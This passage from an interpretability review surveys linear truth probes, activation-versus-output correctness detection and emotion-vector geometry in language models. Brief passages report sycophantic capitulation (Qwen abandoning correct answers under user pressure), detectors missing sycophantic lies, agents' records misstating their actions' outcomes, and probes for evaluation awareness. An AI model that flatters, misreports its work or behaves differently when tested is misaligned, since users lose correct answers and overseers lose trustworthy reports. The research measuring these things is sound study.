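Probes could first detect whether a statement was true at much later layers for arithmetic than for facts about cities. At layer 12, a probe for one-operation sums scored only about 0.65 on its own task. Truth also became detectable late for statements that involved counting five or six cities, but early for those that involved two, perhaps because the model can check each city separately without counting. The team also tested lists of three and four cities, and most of the drop in performance came when the third city was added.

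Probes trained on easier tasks also transferred poorly to the harder ones. On five-city counting at layer 25, a probe trained on that task scored 0.82, while one trained on two-city counting scored 0.57. Probes trained on two-operation arithmetic scored below 0.65 on three-operation arithmetic.

These results are harder to interpret than the negation failure. The more difficult statements were also longer, and Poulis and colleagues didn't check whether the models could judge the statements correctly when asked. If Llama can't work out a three-step sum internally, its activations don't encode whether a statement about that sum is true, so no probe could detect it.

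The probe directions changed when the prompt asked whether the statement was correct. One version put "Is the following correct?" before the statement and "Answer:" after it. For the first three tasks in the table, the new directions were nearly perpendicular to the old ones, although different ways of asking produced similar directions. Asking also improved transfer from arithmetic to facts. Probes trained on two-operation arithmetic had worked poorly on the three factual tasks, but now averaged 0.96 on them. Adding a nonsense phrase or an instruction to read the sentence also shifted the directions somewhat, but didn't improve transfer in this way.

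When the team kept the question but left out "Answer:", the directions stayed close to the originals. This suggests that where one reads the activation matters as much as the instruction. After "Answer:", the model is about to write its answer, and the probe may be detecting the coming word. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) documents this problem in models that reason in writing. A probe for the final answer performed at chance sixteen tokens before the answer first appeared in the conclusion and reached 0.857 one token before it.

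### How a truth direction can arise in training

A language model learns only to predict text, and its training text includes falsehoods. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) proposes that separating true from false still helps prediction because false statements tend to occur together. In a collection of news articles with labelled events, about 2% of the events were definitely false. Two events from the same article were both false about twice as often as they would be if falsehoods occurred independently.

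The team turned this idea into artificial data. Each training example consists of a subject, an attribute, a second subject and a second attribute. A true example might be "France Paris Japan Tokyo". In a false example, random attributes replace both correct ones, as in "France Rome Japan Oslo". When the model reaches "Japan", it can predict the next token better if it has noticed whether the first pair was right. With many possible attributes, and a share ρ of true examples, noticing this saves up to

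```
H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂ (1 − ρ)
```

bits per example. This is 1 bit if half the examples are true, and 0.08 bits if 99% are.

A transformer with a single attention layer and no MLP can make use of this. The first thing it learns is to predict "Paris" after "France". Then its attention block learns to write contributions that cancel when a subject and its attribute match:

```
"France" adds   − France + score for Paris
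"Paris" adds    + France − score for Paris
"Rome" adds     + Italy  − score for Rome
```

If the terms are equally large, those for "France Paris" sum to zero. "France Rome" leaves four terms, so the vector for a false pair is longer. No linear probe can detect this difference in length yet, because the leftover terms point in a different direction for each false pair.

Layer normalisation turns the difference in length into a difference in direction. If every vector also contains a common part of length 1, such as a marker of position, and each leftover term has length 1, then a true pair has a total length of 1 and a false pair √5, or about 2.24. After the model divides each vector by its length, the common part is 1 for the true pair and 0.45 for the false one. A projection onto the common part therefore separates true pairs from false ones, whichever facts are involved. Normalisation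 also enlarges the scores for the next token after a true pair, so the model predicts "Tokyo" with more confidence.

Ravfogel and colleagues proved that, in their simplified model, no linear separation exists at the first attribute without normalisation. They also trained a version that had to learn its own embeddings and attention pattern, using data in which 99% of examples were true. It memorised the facts within 1,000 batches, but truth became linearly accessible only after about 7,500 batches, when it emerged fairly suddenly. At roughly the same time, the model learned to be less confident after a false pair.

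Some predictions of the theory hold in Llama 3 8B. Putting two false sentences before a statement, instead of two true ones, made the correct completion about 4.5 times less likely. Adding a difference-of-means truth vector at layer 11 made it more likely again, which is evidence that later layers respond to the direction. Vicidomini's measurements also fit the theory. In 14 small models, at the layer where truth was most readable, the attention block's output separated true statements from false ones better than the MLP block's output did. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, a single direction scored 0.938 on well-known facts but 0.792 on a set of facts of which the model could complete only 32%, as we would expect if truth directions depend on memorised facts.

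The toy model explains only part of what Poulis and colleagues found. It has no negation, and a true pair is one whose attribute usually accompanies the subject in the training data. The model therefore computes whether a subject and an attribute belong together, which is the polarity-dependent component in sentences about cities. It doesn't explain how the general component overtakes the polarity-dependent one in the middle layers. Ravfogel and colleagues say their mechanism is probably one of several.

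### Surface cues and wording

A probe's score means little unless we know how well the wording alone would score. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) calls the score from simple features of the input a floor, and the best possible score from the whole input a ceiling. The evidence about the model is how far the probe's score rises from the floor towards the ceiling.

Garg applied this to the probes of Marks and Tegmark. When transferred to statements about Spanish-English translations, the probes scored 0.97 against a floor of 0.49, so the text alone can't explain their success. Probes trained on "larger than" statements did much worse on "smaller than" ones. A classifier given only the text scores 0.00 there, because the same pair of numbers now has the opposite label. Probes on the activations of the 13-billion-parameter model scored 0.07, hardly better, while those on the activations of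 the 70-billion-parameter model scored 0.55. This resembles the negation failure and suggests that the smaller model's probe had learned more about the numbers than about the truth of the claim.

A full stop at the end of a statement can affect how truth appears to be encoded. Vicidomini compared pairs such as "The Sun is a star." and "The Sun is a planet." With the full stop, the last token is the same in both sentences, so no method can separate them before the first layer. Without it, the last token is the answer itself, and a single direction did nearly as well as a full linear probe. Vicidomini attributes this result, which would make truth look one-dimensional, to the identity of the answer word.

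Researchers also have to choose the prompts that define a direction. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, August 2026) measured how much this choice matters for evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. Noël combined six ways of announcing a test with six ways of presenting a task as ordinary use, and computed a difference-of-means vector for each of the 36 combinations, keeping the tasks the same. Two vectors from the same wording but different tasks had a cosine of 0.9995, compared with 0.37 for two vectors from different wordings.

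Changing the wording could also reverse a study's conclusion. Across four Qwen2.5 models, the correlation between model size and the probe's score was 0.94 with one wording and −0.82 with another. Only 0.8% of the variance in scores came from differences between the models. Averaging over many wordings would make the comparison more reliable, but adding test items would hardly help.

These figures are for evaluation awareness and might be different for truth. Noël points out that researchers build truth directions with the same method, and the effect of asking Llama for a verdict shows that these directions can be affected too.

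### Probes that transfer better

A probe may fail on a new kind of statement even if a general truth direction exists. With few kinds of training examples, many directions fit equally well, and training may produce one that works only for those kinds. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) make this argument in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, using results from Llama 3.3 70B. Probes trained on any one of five kinds of truth (definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics) worked well on the other four.

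The detectors failed almost completely on sycophantic lying, in which the model abandons its earlier answer to agree with the user (AUROC about 0.55). Another failure is more debatable. In one dataset, the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest, and a true statement counted as a lie because it went against the instruction. A detector of falsehood should not flag true statements, so missing these is a fault only if the detector is meant to detect dishonesty.

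A single linear probe trained on all the datasets together performed well on each of them, so there is a direction that covers them all. Ying and colleagues also found directions that worked for only one kind of truth, and conclude that general and specific directions coexist. Steering with the specific directions made the model more confident in correct answers, while steering with the general one slightly reduced performance. The direction that transfers best may therefore not be one the model relies on.

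The correlation between two probes' scores on the test data predicted transfer almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.98, while the ordinary cosine gave an R² of only 0.56. As with the semantic axes in Llama, this correlation depends on the spread of the activations as well as the angle between the two directions. The close fit is less surprising than it looks, because a probe trained on the test domain is nearly perfect there, so any probe that agrees with it must also do well. Still, the comparison shows that two probes can do almost the same thing even when their ordinary cosine is low.

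Detecting errors in a model's own answers is harder, because a correct answer may also be shorter or more fluent. In *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026) added the word "True" or "False" after each answer and trained probes to classify whether the added word was right. Each answer was equally likely to come with either word, so its length and style did not indicate the correct classification. After training on one set of trivia questions, the probes scored 0.68 to 0.74 on a second set and 0.57 to 0.68 on a third, which covered obscure subjects. They outperformed probes trained with ordinary labels in five of six comparisons.

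Small neural networks mostly outperformed linear probes in these tests, and Bhandari and colleagues infer that a single direction misses part of the signal. Their labels allow another explanation. The activation might store the answer's correctness along one direction and the added word along another. A small neural network can compute whether the two agree, but a weighted sum of them cannot. The linear probe would then fail even if correctness itself were encoded linearly.

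### Whether activations reveal more than answers

A probe that detects a model's errors seems to show that the model had the right information but didn't use it. Orgad and colleagues reported that models sometimes encode a correct answer while writing a wrong one. Gekhman and colleagues extracted more knowledge from activations than from output probabilities, with a relative gap of 40%.

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, found a case where a probe seems to do far better than the model's own answers. They asked Qwen3-0.6B whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from its premises. It answered "yes" every time, although half of them did not follow. A linear probe on its activations separated the two halves with an AUROC of 0.964.

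However, the model's output already contained most of this information. The score for "yes" minus the score for "no" tended to be higher for valid conclusions, with an AUROC of 0.887, but it was above zero in every case, so the model always answered "yes". Subtracting the same constant from every difference raised accuracy from 50% to 81%, and including four worked examples in the prompt had about the same effect. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the probe had almost no advantage left.

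*A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) made a similar comparison for models that write code, using their confidence in the tokens they had written.

| Model and task | AUROC from activations | AUROC from the output |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, logical conclusions | 0.964 | 0.887 |
| Qwen3-8B, logical conclusions | 0.989 | 0.980 |
| DiffuCoder-7B, code | 0.842 | 0.838 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, code | 0.677 | 0.703 |

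The size of the gap also depends on which output one compares with the activations. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, computed a difference-of-means vector from fifty questions and used it to choose among possible answers. On factual questions, this method was right up to 32 percentage points more often than choosing the answer whose wording the model gave the highest probability. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the advantage was 38 to 52 points with a vector computed from TruthfulQA's own questions, but a vector from ordinary factual questions didn't transfer. This probability is a poor baseline, though, because a correct answer can be improbable just because its phrasing is unusual. Villuri and colleagues avoided this problem by asking for a single "yes" or "no".

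A correctness probe may also partly detect how difficult a question is. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), activations improved the prediction of correct answers by at most about 3 percentage points over features of the prompt. The improvement was larger, at 7.4 points, for predicting whether the model would refuse to answer or make something up. This makes sense because refusal is the model's own behavior, while correctness depends on facts outside the model. But *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) found that activations could still distinguish a right from a wrong answer to the same question, which difficulty can't explain.

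*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) found that a linear probe on a model's activations estimated the chance that an answer was right much better than the model's stated confidence did. But for choosing between answers, the probe was only about as good as taking the most common answer from several attempts.

The gap is larger in *Claim Laundering* (2026), which studied models that decide whether an AI agent's last action, such as a tap on a phone screen, took effect. The models' own scores tended to follow the agent's written record, even when the record was wrong. Linear probes on the models' activations predicted the real outcome better, with AUROCs between 0.77 and 1.00.

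## The arrangement of 171 emotion concepts

Psychologists often describe an emotion by its valence (how pleasant it is) and its arousal (how intense or activated it is). Joy and terror are both high in arousal but opposite in valence, while serenity is pleasant and low in arousal. In 1980 James Russell proposed that emotions plotted on these two axes lie roughly on a circle around a neutral centre, an arrangement called the affective circumplex. The axes resemble the evaluation and activity factors that Osgood and colleagues found in ratings of ordinary words.

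In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) extracted 171 emotion directions from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and examined how they are arranged. The arrangement looked much like Russell's map of emotions. Several groups have since repeated the work on other models, with mixed results for arousal.

### From stories to vectors

Claude wrote 12 stories, each about a paragraph long, for every combination of 171 emotion words and 100 topics, or 205,200 stories in total. In each story, a character feels the emotion. Because every emotion covers the same topics, a difference between the "afraid" stories and the "calm" ones can't come from a difference in topic.

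Sofroniew and colleagues then ran Claude on the stories and averaged the activations over all tokens from the 50th onward, by which point the emotion should be apparent. They averaged again over the 1,200 stories for each emotion and subtracted the mean over all emotions:

```
v_e = mean(h over stories for emotion e) − mean over all 171 emotions
```

Subtracting the mean removes whatever the stories have in common, such as being short fiction about a person with strong feelings. Suppose the averages are (10, 2) for afraid, (10, 1) for nervous and (10, −3) for joyful. The cosine between afraid and joyful is 0.88 before the subtraction. The mean of the three is (10, 0), and subtracting it leaves (0, 2), (0, 1) and (0, −3), so the cosine between afraid and joyful becomes −1. A negative cosine means two emotions differ from the average emotion in opposite ways.

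The vectors still responded to some things unrelated to emotion. To reduce this, the team ran Claude on emotionally neutral transcripts and found the top principal components that together explained half the variance in the activations. They removed these components from every vector, using the same arithmetic as ablation. The main results were similar without this step. Most of the analysis uses a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model.

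The vectors seem to capture the intended emotions. When the team projected the "sad" vector through the unembedding, it raised the scores of "grief", "tears" and "lonely". Hong (2026), in *Reproduction Report (Part 1)*, repeated the extraction at full scale on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using stories Llama had written itself. For 57 of the 171 emotions, the emotion's own word was among the 20 tokens its vector raised most. Hong also wrote 12 short messages that implied an emotion without naming it, such as one about a dog that had died. For nine of the messages, the vector for the implied emotion matched the activation better than the other 11 vectors did.

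### The map in Claude

Emotions with similar meanings had similar vectors, and the vectors for opposites such as joy and sadness had negative cosine similarity. Sofroniew and colleagues sorted the vectors into ten groups with k-means, which assigns each vector to the nearest of ten centres and adjusts the centres until the groups stop changing. One group contained joy, excitement and elation; another contained sadness, grief and melancholy; and a third contained anger, hostility and frustration.

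The first principal component of the 171 vectors explained 26% of their variance and ran from fear and panic to joy and optimism. The second explained 15% and separated serene and reflective states from angry and playful ones. (Some of the paper's figures give 27% and 14%.) Each explained far more than the roughly 0.6% expected if the vectors had spread equally in every available direction. Together they still leave 59% of the variance unexplained. Separating anger clearly from fear, for example, requires other directions, because both emotions are unpleasant and intense.

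The team compared the components with human ratings that Russell and Albert Mehrabian published in 1977, which cover 45 of the 171 emotions. Positions on the first component correlated with ratings of pleasantness at 0.81, and positions on the second correlated with ratings of arousal at 0.66. The first component therefore shares about two-thirds of its variance with the pleasantness ratings, while the second shares 44% with the arousal ratings.

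Sofroniew and colleagues did not find this surprising. They expected that a simple text-embedding model might produce a similar structure from the stories, or even from the emotion words alone. They treated the map as a sanity check on their vectors.

### Why arousal did not count as replicated

*Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, September 2026) repeated the analysis on the base version of Google's Gemma 2 27B. A base model has had no training as an assistant, so anything it shares with Claude can't depend on such training. Because the original stories were not public, Hollowell had the same version of Claude write another 205,200 to the same design. Hollowell checked 300 by hand and judged that 298 clearly depicted the right emotion.

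Gemma's first two components explained 26.7% and 13.4% of the variance, close to the figures for Claude. The correlation with human ratings was 0.72 for valence (95% interval 0.54 to 0.85) and 0.67 for arousal (0.48 to 0.80). These intervals are wide because only 45 emotions had ratings, so neither correlation differs detectably from Claude's.

K-means starts from random centres, and different starts gave noticeably different groups. The average agreement between runs was 0.69, where 1 means identical groups and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Joy, anger and fear formed recognisable groups that matched Claude's, while emotions such as "infatuated" and "bored" moved between groups. The nearest neighbours don't depend on the grouping, and they were very close. For example, the cosine between "afraid" and "scared" was 0.987.

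Hollowell still did not count arousal as replicated, because an axis also had to stay stable across layers and across sets of emotions. Valence did, but arousal aligned with the second component only in the later layers, and only when the analysis included all 171 emotions. When Hollowell refitted the components on the 45 rated emotions alone, the second component no longer tracked arousal. On random sets of 27 emotions, arousal failed to align with the second component about two-thirds of the time, and the median correlation fell to 0.43. This probably explains why other researchers, working with 27 emotions, had found no single component for arousal.

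The instability is mainly in which component carries arousal, rather than in whether the model encodes it. Gemma's third component explained 11.6% of the variance, nearly as much as the second, so the two can easily rotate or swap places. The best combination of the two had a correlation of 0.75 with the arousal ratings, and a supervised fit that used more components reached 0.89. Sofroniew and colleagues had already noted that arousal in Claude was spread over the second and third components, in proportions that varied by layer, so the failure doesn't show that Gemma differs from Claude. The second principal component is therefore a poor definition of arousal, and a study with fewer emotions may miss arousal even though it is linearly accessible.

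### Six models of one family

A month later, *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (Hollowell, 2026) compared the base and post-trained versions of Gemma 2 at three sizes, using the same stories for all six models.

| Model | First component | Second component | Valence correlation | Arousal correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B base | 31.6% | 12.8% | 0.71 | 0.50 |
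| 2B post-trained | 31.9% | 12.7% | 0.76 | 0.36 |
| 9B base | 29.8% | 13.9% | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| 9B post-trained | 29.2% | 13.6% | 0.78 | 0.55 |
| 27B base | 26.7% | 13.4% | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| 27B post-trained | 27.3% | 12.9% | 0.77 | 0.58 |

The maps were nearly the same. The tables of cosines between all pairs of emotions agreed at above 0.99 in every comparison. Hollowell also fitted a transformation from one model's vectors to another's, allowing only a rotation or reflection and a single change of scale, and used it to predict the vectors of emotions left out of the fit. When the transformation went from the 2B base model to the 27B base model, every prediction was closer to the correct vector than to any of the other 170, even though the larger model's activations have twice as many coordinates.

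Larger models gave less of their variance to the first component, contrary to Hollowell's prediction. The participation ratio measures how many directions effectively share the variance:

```
PR = (Σ λ_k)² / Σ λ_k²
```

The effective number of components is 1 if a single component accounts for all the variance and n if n components share it equally. It rose from 6.9 in the 2B base model to 8.4 in the 27B base model. The first component tracked valence about equally well at every size, but the larger models appear to make more use of other distinctions. Size may not be the cause, because Google trained the two smaller models to imitate a larger one and trained the 27B model from scratch.

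The apparent rise in the arousal correlation with model size is less secure. Hollowell used layer 17 of the 2B model, rounding down from 17.33, which is two-thirds of its 26 layers. At layer 18, the base model's arousal correlation was 0.66 instead of 0.50, almost as high as in the 27B model. The rounding can therefore account for nearly the whole trend among the base models.

Post-training raised the valence correlation slightly at every size and lowered the arousal correlation, but all the changes were smaller than the threshold Hollowell had set beforehand. "Regretful" and "guilty" were among the six emotions that moved furthest on the two main axes at all three sizes. Hollowell tested whether self-conscious moral emotions move more in general and found no clear effect, though only seven such emotions were available.

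### A circle or a V

If strongly pleasant and strongly unpleasant emotions both tend to be intense, the map should look like a V, with neutral at the bottom and positive and negative emotions along the two arms. Many recent psychological studies describe this shape instead of a circle. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (Choi and Weber, 2026) reports it in Gemma 2 9B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 70B Instruct.

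Choi and Weber used Reddit comments that human raters had labelled as neutral or with emotions from a set of 27. Each model had to name the emotion in a comment, and they kept the activations from correct answers. They then trained a linear classifier to tell apart each pair of emotions and used its accuracy as the distance between the two. Multidimensional scaling turned these distances into a flat map. The maps matched human ratings of valence and arousal better than chance in 36 of Gemma's 42 layers and 17 of Mistral's 32.

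A V bends, so Choi and Weber also measured curvature. They compared the straight-line distance between emotions with the distance along a path through neighbouring emotions, the measure used in the Isomap method. If joy were at (2, 2), anger at (−2, 2) and neutral at (0, 0), the straight line from joy to anger would have length 4 and the path through neutral would have length 5.7, a ratio of 1.41. Most of the ratios fell between 1.0 and 1.8 in Gemma and between 0.8 and 1.4 in Mistral. A path can't be shorter than a straight line, so the values below 1 are probably a side effect of using accuracy as a distance.

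Following the curve helped considerably when the researchers arranged the emotions along a single line, but hardly at all in two or more dimensions. They conclude that the space is almost flat, which supports using ordinary directions and principal components for emotions.

Choi and Weber also report that variance spreads over many dimensions, with a participation ratio of about 17 for 20 emotions in Gemma and 9 to 14 in Mistral. Their distance measure may explain much of this. Gemma's classifiers averaged above 90% accuracy, so most pairs of emotions were nearly the same distance apart. Any 20 emotions that are all equally far apart have a participation ratio of 19, because no direction stands out. Hollowell's ratios of 7 to 8, computed from emotion vectors, avoid this problem and are probably a better guide.

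The choice of emotions could also affect whether the arrangement looks like a circle or a V. The Reddit labels have no category for calm, which belongs at the bottom of Russell's circle on the pleasant side. The 171 emotions include "serene" and "depressed", and in Gemma 2 27B Hollowell found only a weak correlation (0.24) between how extreme an emotion's valence is and how high its arousal is.

### When studies disagree about the same model

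In *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models*, Jeong (2026) applied the same procedure to twelve models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, from six model lines. The models read short third-person passages about 21 emotions, and Jeong tabulated the cosines between every pair of emotion vectors. For the post-trained models in five of the lines, the rank correlation between any two models' tables was between 0.74 and 0.92. The exception was Gemma 3 1B, whose base version correlated with every other model at only about 0.2. Its activations for unrelated sentences were almost parallel, with an average cosine of 0.997, which makes comparisons based on cosines unreliable.

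Models that arrange emotion concepts similarly can still behave differently. The emotion tables of Qwen 2.5 1.5B and Llama 3.2 3B had a correlation of 0.81, but under repeated pressure from the user, Qwen gave up a correct answer in 80% of test conversations and Llama did so in 20%.

Agreement largely disappeared when Jeong changed the procedure and kept the model fixed. One alternative is to take the vectors from text the model writes, rather than from passages it reads. The two methods gave tables with a correlation of only 0.09 in Mistral 7B and 0.36 in Llama 3.1 8B. Within the writing method, varying eight details reduced the correlation to between 0.02 and 0.03 in both models. These details were:

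- the number of prompts and the number of samples
- whether the model chose its words partly at random, and how long a text could be
- the token and the layer at which Jeong read the activation
- whether the prompt had chat formatting
- how Jeong subtracted a baseline and rescaled the vectors

With those details fixed, storing the model's weights as 8-bit integers instead of 16-bit numbers lowered the correlation to 0.22 in Mistral and 0.53 in Llama.

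The choice of baseline alone can change a map a great deal. In the earlier example with three emotions, suppose a researcher subtracts a neutral average of (8, 0) instead of the average emotion. Afraid becomes (2, 2) and joyful becomes (2, −3). Their cosine is −0.2 instead of −1 because both vectors now contain the difference between emotional and neutral text.

Some of the disagreement is probably also noise. In the precision test, each model wrote ten texts from each of five templates for every emotion, always choosing the most likely next token. Repeating a template this way should produce the same text, so the 50 samples may amount to only five. Scherbakov and colleagues found that vectors from so few texts are noisy. Lower precision could also change one early word and therefore everything the model writes after it. When Hollowell kept the stories fixed and compared 16-bit with 32-bit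 numbers, the cosine similarity between the two versions of every vector was at least 0.9998.

The near-zero correlations therefore show that two studies can report different maps for reasons unrelated to the models. A model could still have a stable arrangement of emotions. Hollowell's comparison with Claude is more informative than most because it kept every step the original team disclosed.

### What the stories contribute

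Claude wrote the stories used to make both its own map and Gemma's. If it writes similar stories for "afraid" and "scared", any method that compares texts will place the two close together. Hollowell divided the topics into two halves and matched emotions between them using only word counts. This method identified the right emotion among 171 about 88% of the time, and removing single-word emotion names made no difference. Accurate matching between models is therefore weaker evidence of a shared inner structure than it first appears.

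To test the original team's suspicion about simple embeddings, Hollowell also applied the same extraction to each Gemma model's table of token embeddings, before any layer had run. After the cleaning step, the first component correlated with valence ratings at 0.48 to 0.51 in all six models, but the second correlated with arousal at only 0.13 to 0.18. In the 27B base model, most of the close neighbours were already close together at this stage. For example, "afraid" and "scared" had a cosine similarity of 0.96.

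The suspicion was therefore largely right about valence and the similarity of neighbouring emotions, but the layers seem to add arousal. This may be because a story's vocabulary can convey that a character is unhappy, while the intensity of the feeling depends more on what happens. Hollowell's tests can't confirm that explanation, and they measured arousal only on the second component of the embeddings. Arousal moves easily between components, so a trained probe might find more of it in the embeddings.

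van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, separated the writer of the stories from the reader. In their June study, the Swiss model Apertus-8B and Google's Gemma-4-E4B each wrote nine stories per emotion, and each model read both sets. The table gives the highest correlation that any layer reached.

| Reader | Writer | Valence | Arousal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | Apertus-8B | 0.72 | 0.17 |
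| Apertus-8B | Gemma-4-E4B | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | Apertus-8B | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | Gemma-4-E4B | 0.83 | 0.41 |

For arousal, the results depended far more on which model wrote the stories than on which model read them. Apertus did better on Gemma's stories than on its own, so the effect isn't due to models understanding their own writing best. Van der Ben and colleagues suggest that Gemma's stories vary more in intensity. The results for valence depended much less on the writer. Taking the best of 30 or 40 layers somewhat inflates all these figures, and nine stories per emotion is a small sample. But both limits apply to all four rows and don't explain the gap in arousal.

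Text written by people is a better test of whether the map goes beyond one model's idea of emotional fiction. Choi and Weber provide some evidence of this kind, using Reddit comments that people wrote and labelled. However, they told each model to choose from a list of emotion words and kept only the comments it labelled correctly, about 19% for Gemma and 14% for Mistral. Those comments probably had the most obvious emotions, and the activations may partly reflect the label the model was about to give.

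Hollowell checked the vectors on 723 documents that had produced some of the strongest responses in a collection of web text, books and conversations. Vectors with high cosine similarity tended to respond to the same tokens, and the correlation between cosine similarity and similarity of response was 0.907. Much of this follows from geometry, because two similar directions give similar readings on almost any text. The result shows that the vectors respond to ordinary text roughly as their angles would predict, but not that extracting the vectors from such text would produce the same map.

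The human ratings in the comparison are also about words. Russell and Mehrabian had 300 people rate 151 emotion terms on a version of the semantic differential, which records what people take "afraid" to mean, not what happens to them when they are afraid. Hollowell obtained broadly similar results with two newer and larger sets of word ratings, so the match doesn't depend on one old survey. But Claude learned these words from human writing and then wrote stories to illustrate them, so we would expect its stories to group emotions much as people group the words. A model can recover much of that grouping from the stories' vocabulary.

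## How emotional content changes across layers and tokens, and what it causes

An emotion vector averages over whole stories, so it doesn't show at which words and layers the emotion appears, or whether the model uses it. To find out, researchers have measured the projection onto such a vector at each token and layer, then changed that projection while the model ran. Most of the evidence comes from Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the approach began with a simpler property, sentiment, meaning how positive or negative a text is.

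### The sentiment direction

Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, studied GPT-2 and Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. They filled in a template for a short film review with an adjective and a verb that were either both positive or both negative. From the activations on the adjectives, they computed a sentiment direction in five ways, including a difference of means, a linear probe and the first principal component. In the first layer of the smallest GPT-2, the five directions had pairwise cosine similarities of 0.73 to 0.99, so they were probably estimates of the same thing.

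A word's projection onto this direction changes as its context becomes available. In "don't doubt it", the word "doubt" starts on the negative side and moves to the positive side within a few layers. Tigges and colleagues collected 27 such examples and found that 78 to 100% of the negated words switched sides between layer 1 and layer 10, depending on how they computed the direction.

To test whether the models use the direction, the team took 460 pairs of phrases from real film reviews and swapped only the activations' projections onto that direction between the two phrases in each pair. In a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters, this reversed the sentiment classification in 17% of cases with the difference-of-means direction and in 0.6% with a random one. A direction trained to change the output on the template reviews reversed it in 53.5%. On real reviews, directions from the template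 worked best near the middle of the network, which suggests that they capture more than the sentiment of individual words.

Tigges and colleagues also found that sentiment collects at tokens with no sentiment of their own, such as commas, full stops and names. In GPT-2, two attention heads copied sentiment from the adjective and verb to a later occurrence of the word "movie". Heads in later layers then read it from there, as well as from the original words. When the team ablated the sentiment direction everywhere, a model classifying real reviews lost 76% of its accuracy above chance. With a loss that large, a model with 90% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%, would fall to about 60%. Ablating the direction only at commas removed 36% of the accuracy above chance, nearly half of the full effect. A study that examines only emotional words would therefore miss much of the sentiment the model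 uses.

### Four changes of context

Sofroniew and colleagues made small changes to prompts to follow Claude's emotion vectors across layers. In one prompt, a user reports feeling great after taking Tylenol, a painkiller that is dangerous in large doses, and asks for help getting more. The two versions differ only in the first digit of the dose, which is either 1,000 or 8,000 mg. Early layers showed no consistent difference at that digit. In late layers, the "terrified" vector was more active for the larger dose, and the difference was greatest just before the reply. The user is cheerful in both versions, so the vector must have been tracking the danger of the situation rather than the user's expressed mood.

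Another prompt has two versions, which say that things in a marriage have been either "really hard" or "really good" and then describe an anniversary party in identical words. At "hard" and "good", the activation of the "happy" vector differed most between the versions in the early layers. Over the description of the party, the early layers hardly differed between versions, while the late layers kept a difference from the opening. That difference was large again just before the reply, where the model must either congratulate a happy couple or advise a struggling one.

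To test negation, the team compared statements in which a user said they were feeling an emotion with versions in which the user said they were not. In early layers, that emotion's vector was about equally active at the emotion word in both versions, but by the late layers it had dropped to nearly zero in the negated one. Early layers already distinguished the two versions at "now", the last word of the statement, but only later layers did so just before the reply.

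In GPT-2, negation moved a word from one side of the sentiment direction to the other, whereas in Claude it mostly removed the emotion. The two results are compatible. Sentiment has two poles, so something that isn't bad tends to be good, but a person who isn't sad may be angry, bored or calm.

The fourth test used 16 texts that describe two people with different emotions and then mention each person again. The matching emotion vectors were active at the emotion words from the early layers onwards. At a later mention, such as the word "her" for a friend described as calm, the "calm" vector was weak in early layers and grew stronger in later ones, while the vector for the other person's emotion stayed weak. "Her" has no emotional content, so attention must have brought the emotion from the earlier sentence. The model can therefore use a single "calm" direction for several people, because it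 retrieves each person's emotion at the tokens that refer to that person.

Sofroniew and colleagues conclude that early layers encode the emotional connotations of the current words, and later layers encode the emotion relevant to what comes next. The four tests agree, but two use only one prompt each. A low reading in an early layer is weaker evidence than a high reading in a late one, because early layers might encode the danger of an overdose in a direction the story vectors don't capture. Hollowell, who repeated the geometric analysis on Gemma 2 27B, did not reproduce these token-level results and lists them as an open problem.

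### Before the reply, and between two speakers

Sofroniew and colleagues wrote eight prompts for Claude in which the user's mood should differ from that of the reply. In one, the user plans to drive through the night after more than 24 hours without sleep. The researchers measured the emotion vectors at the punctuation ending the user's message, at the colon after the word "Assistant" that marks the start of the reply, and over the first 20 tokens of the reply. Readings at the colon correlated at 0.87 with those in the reply, compared with 0.59 for readings at the end of the user's message. The "loving" vector rose at the colon for all eight prompts, whatever the user's mood.

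The colon has an advantage in predicting the reply's tone because it comes immediately before the reply, where the model is already choosing the first word. The same issue complicates results from truth probes when researchers read them after "Answer:". The reply's tone is partly readable before the reply begins, but a correlation can't show that the vectors at the colon cause that tone.

The team also looked for effects of post-training at the colon, by applying the same vectors to the base and post-trained versions of Claude. Post-training had raised the readings for emotions such as "brooding", "reflective" and "gloomy" and lowered them for "playful", "exuberant" and "enthusiastic". The changes were similar for neutral and emotionally difficult prompts, with a correlation of 0.90. They were larger in later layers, as one would expect if late layers at the colon reflect the tone of the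 coming reply.

A conversation has two participants, so the team next asked whether the model keeps their emotions apart. They had Claude write dialogues between a person and an AI assistant, giving each a randomly chosen emotion, and computed four vectors per emotion:

| | Read during the person's turns | Read during the assistant's turns |
|---|---|---|
| The person's emotion | present speaker | other speaker |
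| The assistant's emotion | other speaker | present speaker |

The two present-speaker vectors for an emotion were very similar, and so were the two other-speaker vectors. But a present-speaker vector and an other-speaker vector were nearly perpendicular, even when they came from the same tokens. The model therefore seems to have one set of vectors for whoever is speaking and another for the other person, rather than one for the user and one for the assistant. Dialogues between two people with ordinary names gave the same pattern. The vectors from stories were closer to the present-speaker vectors than to the other-speaker ones.

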